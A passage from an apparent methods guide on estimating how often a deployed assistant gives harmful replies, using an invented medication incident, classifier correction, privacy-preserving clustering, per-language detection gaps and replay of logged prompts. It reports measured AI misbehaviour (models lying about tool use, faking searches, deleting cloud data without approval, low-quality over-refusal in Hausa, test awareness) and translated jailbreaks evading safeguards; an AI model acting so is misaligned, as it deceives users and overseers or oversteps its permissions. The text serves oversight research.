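The rates of actual distortion are probably lower bounds. The classifiers could detect a case only if the user gave some sign of it in the same conversation, and someone who sends a message that Claude wrote and regrets it a week later has little reason to return to that chat to say so. People who have adopted a false belief usually don't know it is false. But these classifiers had even less validation than the others, with only a handful of real positive examples. One false alarm per 4,000 conversations would account for about half of the 0.048%.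 The harm that nobody reported to Claude is probably larger than that error, but this can't be confirmed from the transcripts.

### What the totals and clusters hide

Clio discards clusters below a minimum size, which removes descriptions of small groups but need not affect the total. Sharma and colleagues calculated their rates from ratings of individual conversations and used the clusters to describe what happened in them. An investigator should do the same, because adding up the sizes of the remaining clusters would leave out every case in the discarded ones.

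The missing descriptions can matter. Suppose that 20 of the 125 bad replies in the invented sample told people to stop taking epilepsy drugs, which can cause dangerous seizures, and that the minimum cluster size is 50 conversations. Clio would either discard those 20 because their cluster was too small or merge them into a broader cluster about medicines. Analyzing all 26 million conversations would solve this, since about 5,200 replies would give that advice. A fault that affected only a dozen people would remain hidden at any sample size. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

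Outsiders can't work out how small a pattern Clio can detect, because Anthropic does not disclose how many clusters it uses. Anthropic withholds the number because people coordinating abuse could use it to keep their activity too small to form its own cluster.

A rate per conversation also doesn't show whether many users had one bad conversation each or a few had dozens. Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone from one chat to the next. In the invented incident, someone might receive the advice on Monday, stop a heart medication on Tuesday, and open a new chat on Thursday to ask about dizziness. Clio would group the first conversation with questions about medicines and the second with questions about dizziness, without linking the two.

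### Other pipelines and formal guarantees

Researchers have done similar analyses of conversations with other developers' assistants. Tamkin and colleagues cite a study that sorted 80,000 conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot into 25 broad categories. Sharma and colleagues mention work on emotional use of ChatGPT that combined an approach like theirs with a randomized trial, which can test whether using the assistant causes a change in well-being. Rates per reply, like those Williams and colleagues gave for ChatGPT, are more useful than a breakdown by topic for estimating how common a known fault is.

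Clio's privacy protection depends on language models following instructions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, point out that those instructions may work differently with a future model. They designed a pipeline at Google Research with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result:

Pr[result with the conversation] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result without it] + δ

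The inequality also holds with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding the limit. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, including a conversation can make any result at most about 11% more likely.

Urania protects privacy by adding random noise at several steps. It computes the cluster centers with a noisy version of k-means, adds noise to each cluster's size, and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200 for each of several conversations in a cluster. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the cluster's description receives only the most frequent keywords, not the conversations, so it can't repeat private details from them.

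This protection makes the descriptions less informative. Keywords such as "warfarin", "dizziness" and "stop" don't show whether the assistant recommended stopping the drug or warned against it. A fixed list may also lack a word for a new fault, although Liu and colleagues describe ways to build the list privately from the conversations being studied.

Adding noise to protect privacy barely reduces the accuracy of a simple count. If the company in the invented incident published its 32,500 occurrences with standard noise for an ε of 0.1, the published number would be within about 30 of the original 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues define the guarantee for one conversation, so someone with many conversations gets weaker protection. To protect whole users, the company could count at most 20 conversations from each and add 20 times as much noise. The error would then be about 600, or 2%, far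 less than the uncertainty from the classifier. Developers could therefore publish counts with a formal privacy guarantee even if they keep using a system like Clio for descriptions.

The guarantee doesn't make a count accurate, and it doesn't apply to pipelines like Clio. Outsiders need to test whether those pipelines leak private details, and *CanaryBench* (2026) is a stress test for such leaks in cluster descriptions.

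### Checking a developer's own figures

Nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate the 0.076% because the conversations are private. The company's researchers chose the week, ran the classifiers and decided what to publish. *Who's in Charge?* has four authors, two of whom work at other institutions, but according to the paper, Sharma, who was at Anthropic, did all the experimental analysis.

The study reports findings that don't flatter Anthropic, such as the high ratings for potentially harmful conversations and the rise soon after a major release, which is some evidence of good faith. But good faith offers little protection against honest mistakes, and a classifier with a 0.5% false-alarm rate could mislead even a careful researcher.

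Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating criteria, so other researchers can already run them on public collections of chats, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and see whether people agree with the ratings. They can't expect to find the same rates, because the mix of conversations is different. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both collections and found that WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for an image generator and that many LMSYS users were testing the limits of the models. Clio is harder to replicate because Anthropic has not released its code, so Liu and colleagues had to build a simplified version for their comparison.

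A real replication would need access to Claude's ordinary traffic. An outside team could work inside Anthropic's secure systems, draw its own random sample and take away only totals. It would need the exact sampling rules and the same versions of Haiku and Opus, which Anthropic would have to keep available. Some of the December 2025 conversations will have been deleted, so the team would probably need a new sample. A different result could then reflect a change in users or models rather than an error in the original study.

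The team would also need permission to read some conversations. Reading 300 of the roughly 1,140 cases labeled as severe reality distortion would let it estimate, to within about 6 percentage points, what share were labeled correctly. To find missed cases, the team would need a much larger random sample of the conversations that Haiku 4.5 screened out. Asking users for consent would be fairer to them, but people whose chats contain something painful or embarrassing might be more likely to refuse, which would bias the result.

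An auditor could test part of the system without reading anyone's chats. It could open ordinary accounts, hold 100 conversations that meet the criteria, and later ask the company how many its classifiers had found. If they had found only 60, the published rate would probably be too low. The company must not be able to recognize the test accounts in advance, and, as with any planted examples, the conversations should be as ambiguous as real ones.

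## Correcting the count for languages the classifier reads badly

So far, the estimate for the invented medication incident has used one sensitivity, 80%, for all 26 million exposed conversations. Suppose the team measured that figure only on English conversations, and that 40% of the traffic, or 10.4 million conversations, was in other languages. The true rate of bad advice there is also 0.125%, which makes 13,000 occurrences, but the classifier catches only half of them. If its specificity is still 99.7%, it flags 0.362% of those conversations. The Rogan–Gladen formula with the English sensitivity then gives:

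(0.00362 − 0.003) ÷ 0.797 ≈ 0.078%

That comes to about 8,100 occurrences, 38% too few. The team wouldn't notice the error from the result, because 0.078% is a plausible rate. Checking a classifier only in English is an easy mistake, and the human check of Anthropic's disempowerment ratings also covered only English.

### Worse behavior and weaker detection

Models often behave worse in languages with little training data, and classifiers often miss more harmful behavior in those languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) sorts languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. High-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the archive, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%.

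The traffic in the invented incident might divide like this:

| Language | Exposed conversations | True rate | Occurrences | Sensitivity | Correct flags per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.6 million | 0.125% | 19,500 | 80% | 1,000 |
| Spanish | 6.4 million | 0.10% | 6,400 | 65% | 650 |
| Hindi | 3 million | 0.15% | 4,500 | 40% | 600 |
| Swahili | 1 million | 0.21% | 2,100 | 25% | 525 |

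Swahili has the highest rate of bad advice and the fewest correct flags, so an engineer who ranked the languages by flags would look at it last. User complaints may not reveal the problem either, because Swahili speakers will probably complain less often if the report form and help pages exist only in English. The lack of complaints will then seem to confirm that bad advice is rare in Swahili.

False alarms can also make the estimate too high. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open safety classifier, describes how such classifiers can learn to give text a higher unsafe score just because it is in a non-Latin script. If specificity in the invented non-English traffic were 99.6% instead of 99.7%, the English correction would return about 21,100 occurrences instead of 8,100. The team therefore can't treat an English-only correction as a safe minimum.

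### How behavior differs by language

The gap between English and low-resource languages was once very large. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that in 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages and raised the rate at which the prompts bypassed one model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

More recent tests find smaller gaps. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of 75 harmful requests in six languages on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model gave no unsafe replies in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. By the rule of three, zero in 75 is compatible with a true English rate of up to 4%. A small classifier labeled every reply, so the measured gap depends on how well that classifier reads Yoruba.

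*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes used human labels. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, with up to about 700 prompts per language. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language was within about 10–15% of English. The models were much weaker against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of these prompts. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in other languages.

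Other studies also found some models less safe in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) covers 1.9 million replies from 61 model configurations in ten languages, and finds 22 configurations more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), six medical models passed 14–36% of safety conversations in Japanese and 8–16% in English.

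A model can also appear safe because it handles the language poorly. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that one model refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language, but a grader rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality. The same model was unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts.

Most of these tests use requests meant to cause trouble, but research on factual errors is closer to the invented incident. *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (2025) finds that models judged authorized health claims most accurately in English and closely related European languages, and less accurately in several widely spoken non-European languages.

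But two studies of hallucination, in which a model states something false or unsupported, disagree about whether scarce training data raises the rate. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) compared English, Danish, German and Icelandic and found higher rates in the lower-resource languages, especially Icelandic. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) found no such relationship across 30 languages. Sindhi had the lowest rate, with 5.8% of tokens (words or pieces of words) hallucinated, even though its Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8%. An investigator therefore has to measure the rate in each language instead of predicting it from the amount of training data.

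### How detection differs by language

The evidence for uneven detection is more consistent. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on pairs of harmful and harmless messages that look alike. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system told harmful from harmless less well than an individual native speaker did. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but performed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a vendor, although the team tested no commercial services.

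They also point out that if the developer reports only false positives, the language a classifier reads worst can look the most fairly treated. A classifier that flags almost nothing in Swahili will rarely flag a harmless Swahili message, but it will miss nearly all the harmful ones.

Language models used as graders have similar problems. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models on five tasks in 25 languages. The consistency of verdicts across languages, measured by Fleiss' kappa (similar to Cohen's kappa, but for more than two sets of ratings), averaged only about 0.3. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies that found low agreement between model graders and people for Bengali, Odia,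 Marathi and Punjabi.

In the joint exercise, the grader disagreed with human labels on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. Japanese is a widely supported language, so a team can't limit its checks to less widely supported ones. The most common cause of disagreement was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the grader often accepted. The bad advice in the invented incident could easily take this form, with "ask your doctor" followed by instructions for stopping the pills.

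### Slang, mixed languages and local criteria

A language label can hide large differences within a language. A language detector would probably label Singlish, an English-based language of Singapore, as English. In *Lost in Localization* (2025), Amazon's Bedrock guardrail scored 71.2 out of 100 for hateful content in Singlish but only 27.2 for self-harm, measured by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity.

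People may also describe self-harm indirectly, in terms that an outsider wouldn't recognize. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) collected 10,003 such prompts in *VEILED-SH*, drawing partly on Singaporean sources. They compared five systems' replies with reference policies based on different practitioner profiles, and the same replies matched some policies better than others. Native speakers can therefore understand a message and still disagree about how to respond.

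Many people switch languages within a sentence or write their own language in Latin letters. *Going PLACES* (2026) compared mixed-language prompts for image generators with versions translated fully into English. For 2.13% of prompts, the classifier ShieldGemma flagged the English version but not the original. It flagged fewer than 10% of the English versions in total, so more than a fifth of those flags disappeared in the mixed text. The comparison doesn't show which of the lost flags were correct. Training on all the ways people write a language may help. *BanglaShield* (2026) trained its classifier on Bangla in its own script, in Latin letters and mixed with other languages.

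Writing the criteria also requires local knowledge. In the joint exercise, the Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the replies by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts invalid. For medical advice, national treatment guidelines can provide a firmer standard. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compares answers to matched English and Hausa prompts with such guidelines, which specify first-choice drugs, prohibited drugs and symptoms that require immediate referral. In the invented incident, if local pharmacies sell a heart medicine without a prescription, the criteria should also cover patients who bought it that way.

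### What developers disclose

Published safety documents give an investigator little help with this correction. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports "Multilingual Safety" as a change from Gemini 3.0 Pro across multiple languages. That change doesn't give either model's failure rate and could hide a decline in one language behind gains in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that output quality varies by language and includes three multilingual tests of capability, which don't measure how often replies are harmful.

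OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* covers a model that classifies content against a written policy. Its initial multi-language evaluation tests the model as a chat assistant, a use OpenAI advises against, rather than as a classifier. To correct the count, an investigator would need the classifier's sensitivity and specificity for the behavior in question in each language.

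### Translating before classifying

A team with a good English classifier can translate text into English before classifying it. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from Meta, compared 27 combinations of translators and classifiers for detecting toxic text in 17 languages. Translation outperformed classifiers trained on a different kind of text in 13 of 16 languages. It outperformed classifiers trained on matching text in the original language in only three of the seven languages that had one.

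The gains were smaller for languages with less data and worse translation, which are the ones the team most needs help with. Some of the language models also refused to translate toxic text. An investigator who counted the refused messages as harmless would discard some of the most likely occurrences. Fine-tuning the translator reduced refusals but could make detection worse in low-resource languages.

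Translation can work even for sensitive conversations. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) reports that translating Levantine Arabic calls into English preserved performance, though on only one dataset. The study also shows why sensitivity alone is not enough to judge a classifier. One multilingual model labeled every call at risk in a test where 52% were, so it had perfect sensitivity but could not tell the calls apart.

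Translation is much less reliable when the meaning depends on wording or culture. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns of errors with dialects and mixed-language text, and says translation can add or remove toxic content. For hateful memes, *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) concludes that machine translation removes context that models need. In the invented incident, a mistranslated "don't" could make good advice look like an occurrence of the harmful behavior. Reviewers should therefore label the original text, and the team should measure the accuracy of the translator and classifier together.

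### Estimating each language separately

The investigator can extend the stratified sampling described earlier to languages:

1. Sort the conversations by language and script, with separate groups for romanized and mixed text.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, and take more from small languages than their share of traffic. A proportional sample of 26,000 conversations would include only 1,000 in Swahili, with about two occurrences.
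3. Have at least two native speakers label each conversation in the original, with help from someone who knows the local medicines. Vij and colleagues also added an "N.A." label for edge cases, and recommend more labels for gibberish and off-topic replies.
4. Measure sensitivity and specificity in each group and correct its count with those figures.
5. Weight the results by traffic:

   occurrences = Σ (exposed conversations in the language × corrected rate in that language)

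The weights matter because the small languages are now overrepresented. In the invented incident, a simple average of the four rates is 0.146%, which would give about 38,000 occurrences instead of 32,500.

Measuring sensitivity in a small language takes a lot of reading. To find 100 occurrences in Swahili, reviewers would have to read about 48,000 random conversations. If a topic filter works in Swahili and again narrows the search to the 1% of conversations about prescription medicines, they would need to read only about 480. Suppose the classifier flagged 25 of those 100 occurrences. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 17% to 34%, which puts the Swahili total between 1,500 and 3,000. But the 480 labels also give the rate directly, and that rate puts the total in a narrower range, about 1,700 to 2,500.

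Obaid ul Islam and colleagues made a separate correction for each of their 30 languages. They multiplied the number of tokens their detector flagged by its precision in that language, then divided by its sensitivity. They had human labels for only five languages. For the rest, they relied on errors that GPT-4 had deliberately inserted. In the five languages with human labels, estimates based on the two kinds of data had a correlation of 0.83. However, all five are high-resource languages, so this is little evidence that the two kinds of data would give similar estimates for Sindhi.

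Their formula is also risky for rare behaviors. The classifier in the invented incident has a precision of only 25% on real traffic, but it would have a precision of 99.6% on a test set that was half occurrences. Using the test-set figure would raise the estimate from 32,500 occurrences to about 129,500. Sensitivity and specificity are safer to carry over from a test set, provided its examples resemble real conversations.

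Some languages will have no usable estimate, and the published result should name them. If the company can't find Swahili-speaking reviewers, it can report 30,400 occurrences in English, Spanish and Hindi and say that it has no estimate for 1 million Swahili conversations. Applying the English rate to those conversations would add 1,250 occurrences, when the true number is 2,100.

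## Replaying logged prompts to separate the fault from the background rate

The estimate of 32,600 occurrences in the invented medication incident, which came from correcting the classifier's count, doesn't show how many of them the update caused and how many the previous version would have produced anyway. The background rate is how often the behavior appears in a version without the fault. The attributable share is the part of the occurrences that the fault added:

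attributable share = (rate on the faulty version − rate on the previous version) ÷ rate on the faulty version

In a replay, the investigator sends the same logged prompts to each version of the model and measures how often each one misbehaves. Comparing the exposure window with the week before it would be unreliable, because people's questions change as well as the model.

### Running a replay

1. Restore the faulty version with the system prompt, tools, sampling settings and safety filters it had at the time. Do the same for the previous version and, if there is one, the repaired version.
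2. Draw logged conversations at random from the exposure window. Cut each one off after a user's message and discard what followed.
3. Generate several replies to each prompt on every version.
4. Remove the version labels, shuffle the replies and grade them against the same written criteria as the original count.
5. Compare the rates, and calculate the uncertainty by prompt instead of by reply.

The filters in step 1 matter because users see only what gets through them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports replay results for the model alone, and OpenAI expected lower rates in its actual product.

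If step 2 replays only the conversations known to contain bad advice, any version will look better on the second try, including the faulty one. This is because some of those prompts had perhaps a one in ten chance of producing bad advice and happened to do so the first time. OpenAI has a test set of real prompts that previously led its models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared it with replay on randomly drawn conversations in 13 cases where a type of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. Random replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the test set predicted 7.

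### The share caused by the invented update

Suppose the team draws 2,000 exposed conversations that mention a medicine. This is a wider group than the 260,000 conversations about prescription medicines, so the rate of bad advice is lower. Each version writes 10 replies to each prompt:

| Version | Bad replies out of 20,000 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 1,200 | 6.0% |
| Previous | 300 | 1.5% |
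| Repaired | 320 | 1.6% |

The attributable share is (6.0 − 1.5) ÷ 6.0, or 75%. The update therefore caused about 24,500 of the 32,600 occurrences, and about 8,100 would have happened anyway. The repaired version is no worse than the previous one, within the margin of error.

If the previous version has a quarter of the faulty version's rate, it still gives the bad advice in about 3,100 of the assistant's 10 million daily conversations. In eight days it would produce as many occurrences as the update added in total.

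Replies to the same prompt resemble one another, as do conversations from the same user. If the correlation between replies to the same prompt is 0.5, the 20,000 replies per version provide about as much information as 3,600 independent ones. The 95% interval for the attributable share then runs from roughly 66% to 81%, or 21,700 to 26,500 occurrences. Treating every reply as independent would give an interval of 72% to 78%, which is far too narrow.

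A bootstrap doesn't require an estimate of the correlation. The team draws 2,000 prompts at random from the original 2,000, allowing repeats, and keeps all the replies to each prompt together. It recalculates the share, repeats the draw and calculation several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. If more conversations are available, 4,000 prompts with 5 replies each would take the same amount of compute and give about as much precision as 6,700 independent replies.

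The total is still less certain than the share. The earlier stratified sample put the total between about 25,000 and 55,000, so a 75% share is about 19,000 to 41,000.

Grading errors can also distort the share. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies on every version, the true rates are about 5.1% and 0.5%, and the attributable share is 90% instead of 75%. The difference between the two rates barely changes because the false alarms largely cancel out. The table has only 1,820 flagged replies, so people can read all of them.

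Finally, 75% is a net figure. The update might have stopped the behavior on prompts where the previous version showed it, while causing it on others. In the extreme case, it caused all 32,600 occurrences and prevented 8,100 different ones. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt would show whether this happened.

### How closely replay matches real traffic

OpenAI has published the most detailed tests of replay, but it uses the method to predict a new model's behavior before release. Three researchers on Williams's team described an early form, "production evaluations", in December 2025. In the 2026 study, the team took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with one model, had its successor rewrite the last reply, and used a grader to look for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the successor's release, they ran the same grader on its real replies. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations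 from four deployments.

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
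| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that replay's predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5, in either direction. But replay underestimated calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, by a factor of 21. It also predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, which actually rose.

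Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 worked about as well as replay overall. Replay did better for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better. Among the behaviors whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, replay came closer for 8 of 11. These larger changes are the relevant ones for an incident, where the investigator already suspects a large change.

Williams and colleagues did not make the GPT-5.4 predictions entirely in advance. They registered a first set before the release, then replaced it in April 2026, after improving their pipeline but before looking at the real rates. After seeing the results, they also corrected a transcription error that had made replay look better than it was.

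Investigating an incident is easier than forecasting one, because the conversations have already happened and nobody has to predict what users will ask. The investigator can also compare one replay with another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this by running the same GPT-5.5 conversations through both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so that pipeline flaws affecting both models equally cancel out. From the results, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It used a lenient significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for testing several behaviors, so ten tests would produce about one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed.

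OpenAI also compared GPT-5.5's replayed replies with its real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior such as deception. The team in the invented incident should make the same check. If 6.0% of the faulty version's logged replies to these prompts were bad but only 3% of its replayed replies are, the restored version is missing something.

### What a replay gets wrong

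*Tools, memory and web pages change.* If the invented assistant looked up a drug on a website that has since corrected its dosage page, a replay with live search could give a safer answer on every version. Williams and colleagues measured this kind of error by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. They found that most of their largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from differences between the replay environment and the real product. With a perfect environment, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a different sampling pipeline, which they have since fixed.

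Replaying an agent with live tools can also repeat the damage, for example by deleting the same files again. OpenAI instead uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. In a test on coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, the simulator could use the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model shown a real run and a simulated one picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the simulator had none of these resources, the rate was 11.6%. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol as both the replayed model and the judge, the rate was 42%.

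The GPT-5.6 replay predicted that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored how its staff actually used Sol, which supports the method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as Sol. A replay of staff coding tasks is weak evidence about rates among ordinary ChatGPT users.

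*Faulty replies influence the rest of the conversation.* Suppose the assistant told someone to stop a heart medication, and the user then asked how quickly to do it. If the team replays the follow-up question, the previous version's input includes the bad advice, and its answer may follow that advice, which inflates the background rate. The team can avoid this by cutting each conversation off before the first bad reply. It can also include prompts from conversations with the previous version. OpenAI similarly drew its coding tasks from use of both the older model and a nearly finished version of the new one.

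*One reply doesn't show what the user would have asked next.* Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement. Relying on a single reply would still be risky for behavior that builds up slowly, such as flattery.

*A replay rarely reproduces the exact reply.* Sampling is partly random, so failing to reproduce the bad advice a user reported doesn't show that the complaint was wrong. This randomness matters less when measuring a rate, but the measured rate can still be wrong if the fault depends on the servers. The word-selection bug that affected Claude in 2025 appeared only with certain batch sizes. Such a bug might not appear on a lightly loaded test server, and the replay would then wrongly put the attributable share near zero.

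*Consent limits which conversations the team can use.* OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT traffic exclude users who opted out of model improvement. If those users ask different questions, the attributable share may differ for them. Replays also can't cover conversations the company never stored. Removing personal details can also change the result. OpenAI suspected that its de-identification step was causing some responses to be wrongly flagged for fabricated facts, possibly more for one model than the other. In the invented incident, deleting a patient's age or diagnosis could change what the assistant should say.

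Public conversations avoid some of these restrictions. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations on five OpenAI models. Of the rates they predicted, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were far larger for behaviors linked to agents, which is unsurprising because WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. An outside researcher would also need access to the faulty version of the model, which the developer has usually withdrawn by then.

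Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave better, but this common problem with tests seems minor for replayed conversations. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of conversations from traditional evaluations.

### Extrapolating to behaviors that are too rare to appear

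OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate the risk from such behaviors using a much smaller test. The test measures each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single reply to it shows the behavior. This probability can be small but measurable even if the prompt's first hundred replies are harmless.

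The method takes the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and fits a straight line:

−ln(−ln *p*) = *c* + *d* × ln *n*

Here *p* is the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds, and *c* and *d* are the constants that fit the data best. Extending the line gives the probability for the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

For example, suppose the team in the invented incident tests 1,000 prompts to see how likely each is to produce advice to stop an epilepsy drug overnight. One prompt in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing it, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance, so −ln *p* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 has a chance of about 4.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%.

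Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the riskiest prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

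They also forecast the chance of at least one bad reply in a whole deployment, which can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If each of 540,000 conversations had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad reply, the chance of at least one would be over 99%. Even with 1,000 test prompts, these forecasts were off by an average factor of about 20, measured on a logarithmic scale. A count with an error that large would be nearly useless, but the forecast can still help a company decide whether to search its logs for a dangerous reply that nobody has reported.

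Measuring a 0.1% chance by sampling takes thousands of replies per prompt. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided sampling by calculating the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, but this leaves out replies that give the same instructions in different words. They also assumed that the test prompts came from the same mix as real use, so a forecast based on ordinary questions about medicines wouldn't cover people who deliberately try to get dangerous advice.

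### Comparing versions in live traffic

A staged rollout can provide the background rate without a replay, because both versions serve traffic at the same time, as they did on day 1 of the invented incident. If the system split traffic between the versions at random, the two groups are comparable, and both have real tools and real follow-up messages.

The comparison also reduces the specificity problem that made the classifier's count so uncertain. Suppose the classifier flags 0.400% of conversations on the update and 0.325% on the previous version. Most of these flags are false alarms, but if both versions produce them at the same rate, subtraction removes them:

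attributable rate = (0.400% − 0.325%) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) = 0.075% ÷ 0.797 ≈ 0.094%

Over 26 million exposed conversations, that comes to about 24,500 occurrences, with a sampling margin of about 4,200. The team now needs to know that the specificity is the same for both versions, rather than its precise value. The update's new writing style may have changed the specificity, so reviewers should label flagged conversations from both groups.

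Live comparisons have their own weaknesses. Many rollouts start with employees, volunteers or one country, so the groups differ in more than the version they used. If the system switches versions mid-conversation, one version's bad advice can affect the other's replies. Small rollouts may contain too few occurrences, as OpenAI found in its A/B tests of GPT-5.1 Instant. The team also can't rerun day 1 with the repaired version, or ethically give patients the faulty one again to get a larger sample.

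When day 1's records survive and the assignment was random, the live comparison is better evidence of how many occurrences the update caused, because it includes the update's effect on what people asked next. Replay is better for finding which part of the update was at fault, since engineers can restore the old system prompt, weights or search tool one at a time and see which change brings the 6.0% rate back down.

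## Using user reports and feedback buttons

All the estimates so far start from the developer's logs. Users supply separate evidence when they press a thumbs-down button, write to support or post a screenshot. Their reports often arrive before anyone has written criteria for a classifier, and some come from customers whose conversations the developer doesn't store. But reports are a poor guide to how common a behavior is, because few users send them and those who do aren't a random sample.

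### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it records | Who sends it, and what stops others | Why publicity can raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether someone liked a reply | Users with a strong reaction. Someone who believes a false answer has no reason to press thumbs-down. | A viral post makes people rate replies they would have ignored. |
| Bug report | A reply or action that looked wrong | Often technical users. Others can't find the form, or blame their own prompt. | A forum thread tells readers how to file one. |
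| Support ticket | A problem that cost someone time or money | Mostly paying customers. Free users may expect no answer. | News of refunds brings in people with older problems. |
| Complaint to a regulator | A grievance worth a formal process | People with a serious loss, sometimes with a lawyer's help. Many don't know which agency to contact. | A campaign group hands out a template. |
| Press account | A case that a journalist found newsworthy and could document | Users, relatives, lawyers and researchers. Shame and privacy keep many quiet. | After one big story, editors look for more like it. |
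| Screenshot that spreads | One reply that someone wanted others to see | People with an audience. Few post chats about their own illness. | Others try to provoke the same reply and post theirs. |

Publicity can add occurrences to the logs. In the invented medication incident, people who read about the bad advice might ask the assistant whether to stop their statins just to test it. If it tells them to stop, the reply meets the written criteria, but no patient was involved. Reviewers should label obvious tests separately.

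A surge in reports can also come from the fault itself, as in August 2025, when complaints about Claude jumped on the day a routine change made one of its bugs worse. To separate the two causes, an investigator should sort reports by the date of the conversation instead of the date of the complaint. Suppose the company in the invented incident receives 20 valid reports while the update is live and 130 more after a newspaper story the following week. Sorted by date of complaint, the problem seems to peak after engineers withdrew the update, even though all 150 reports concern conversations from the four days of the rollout.

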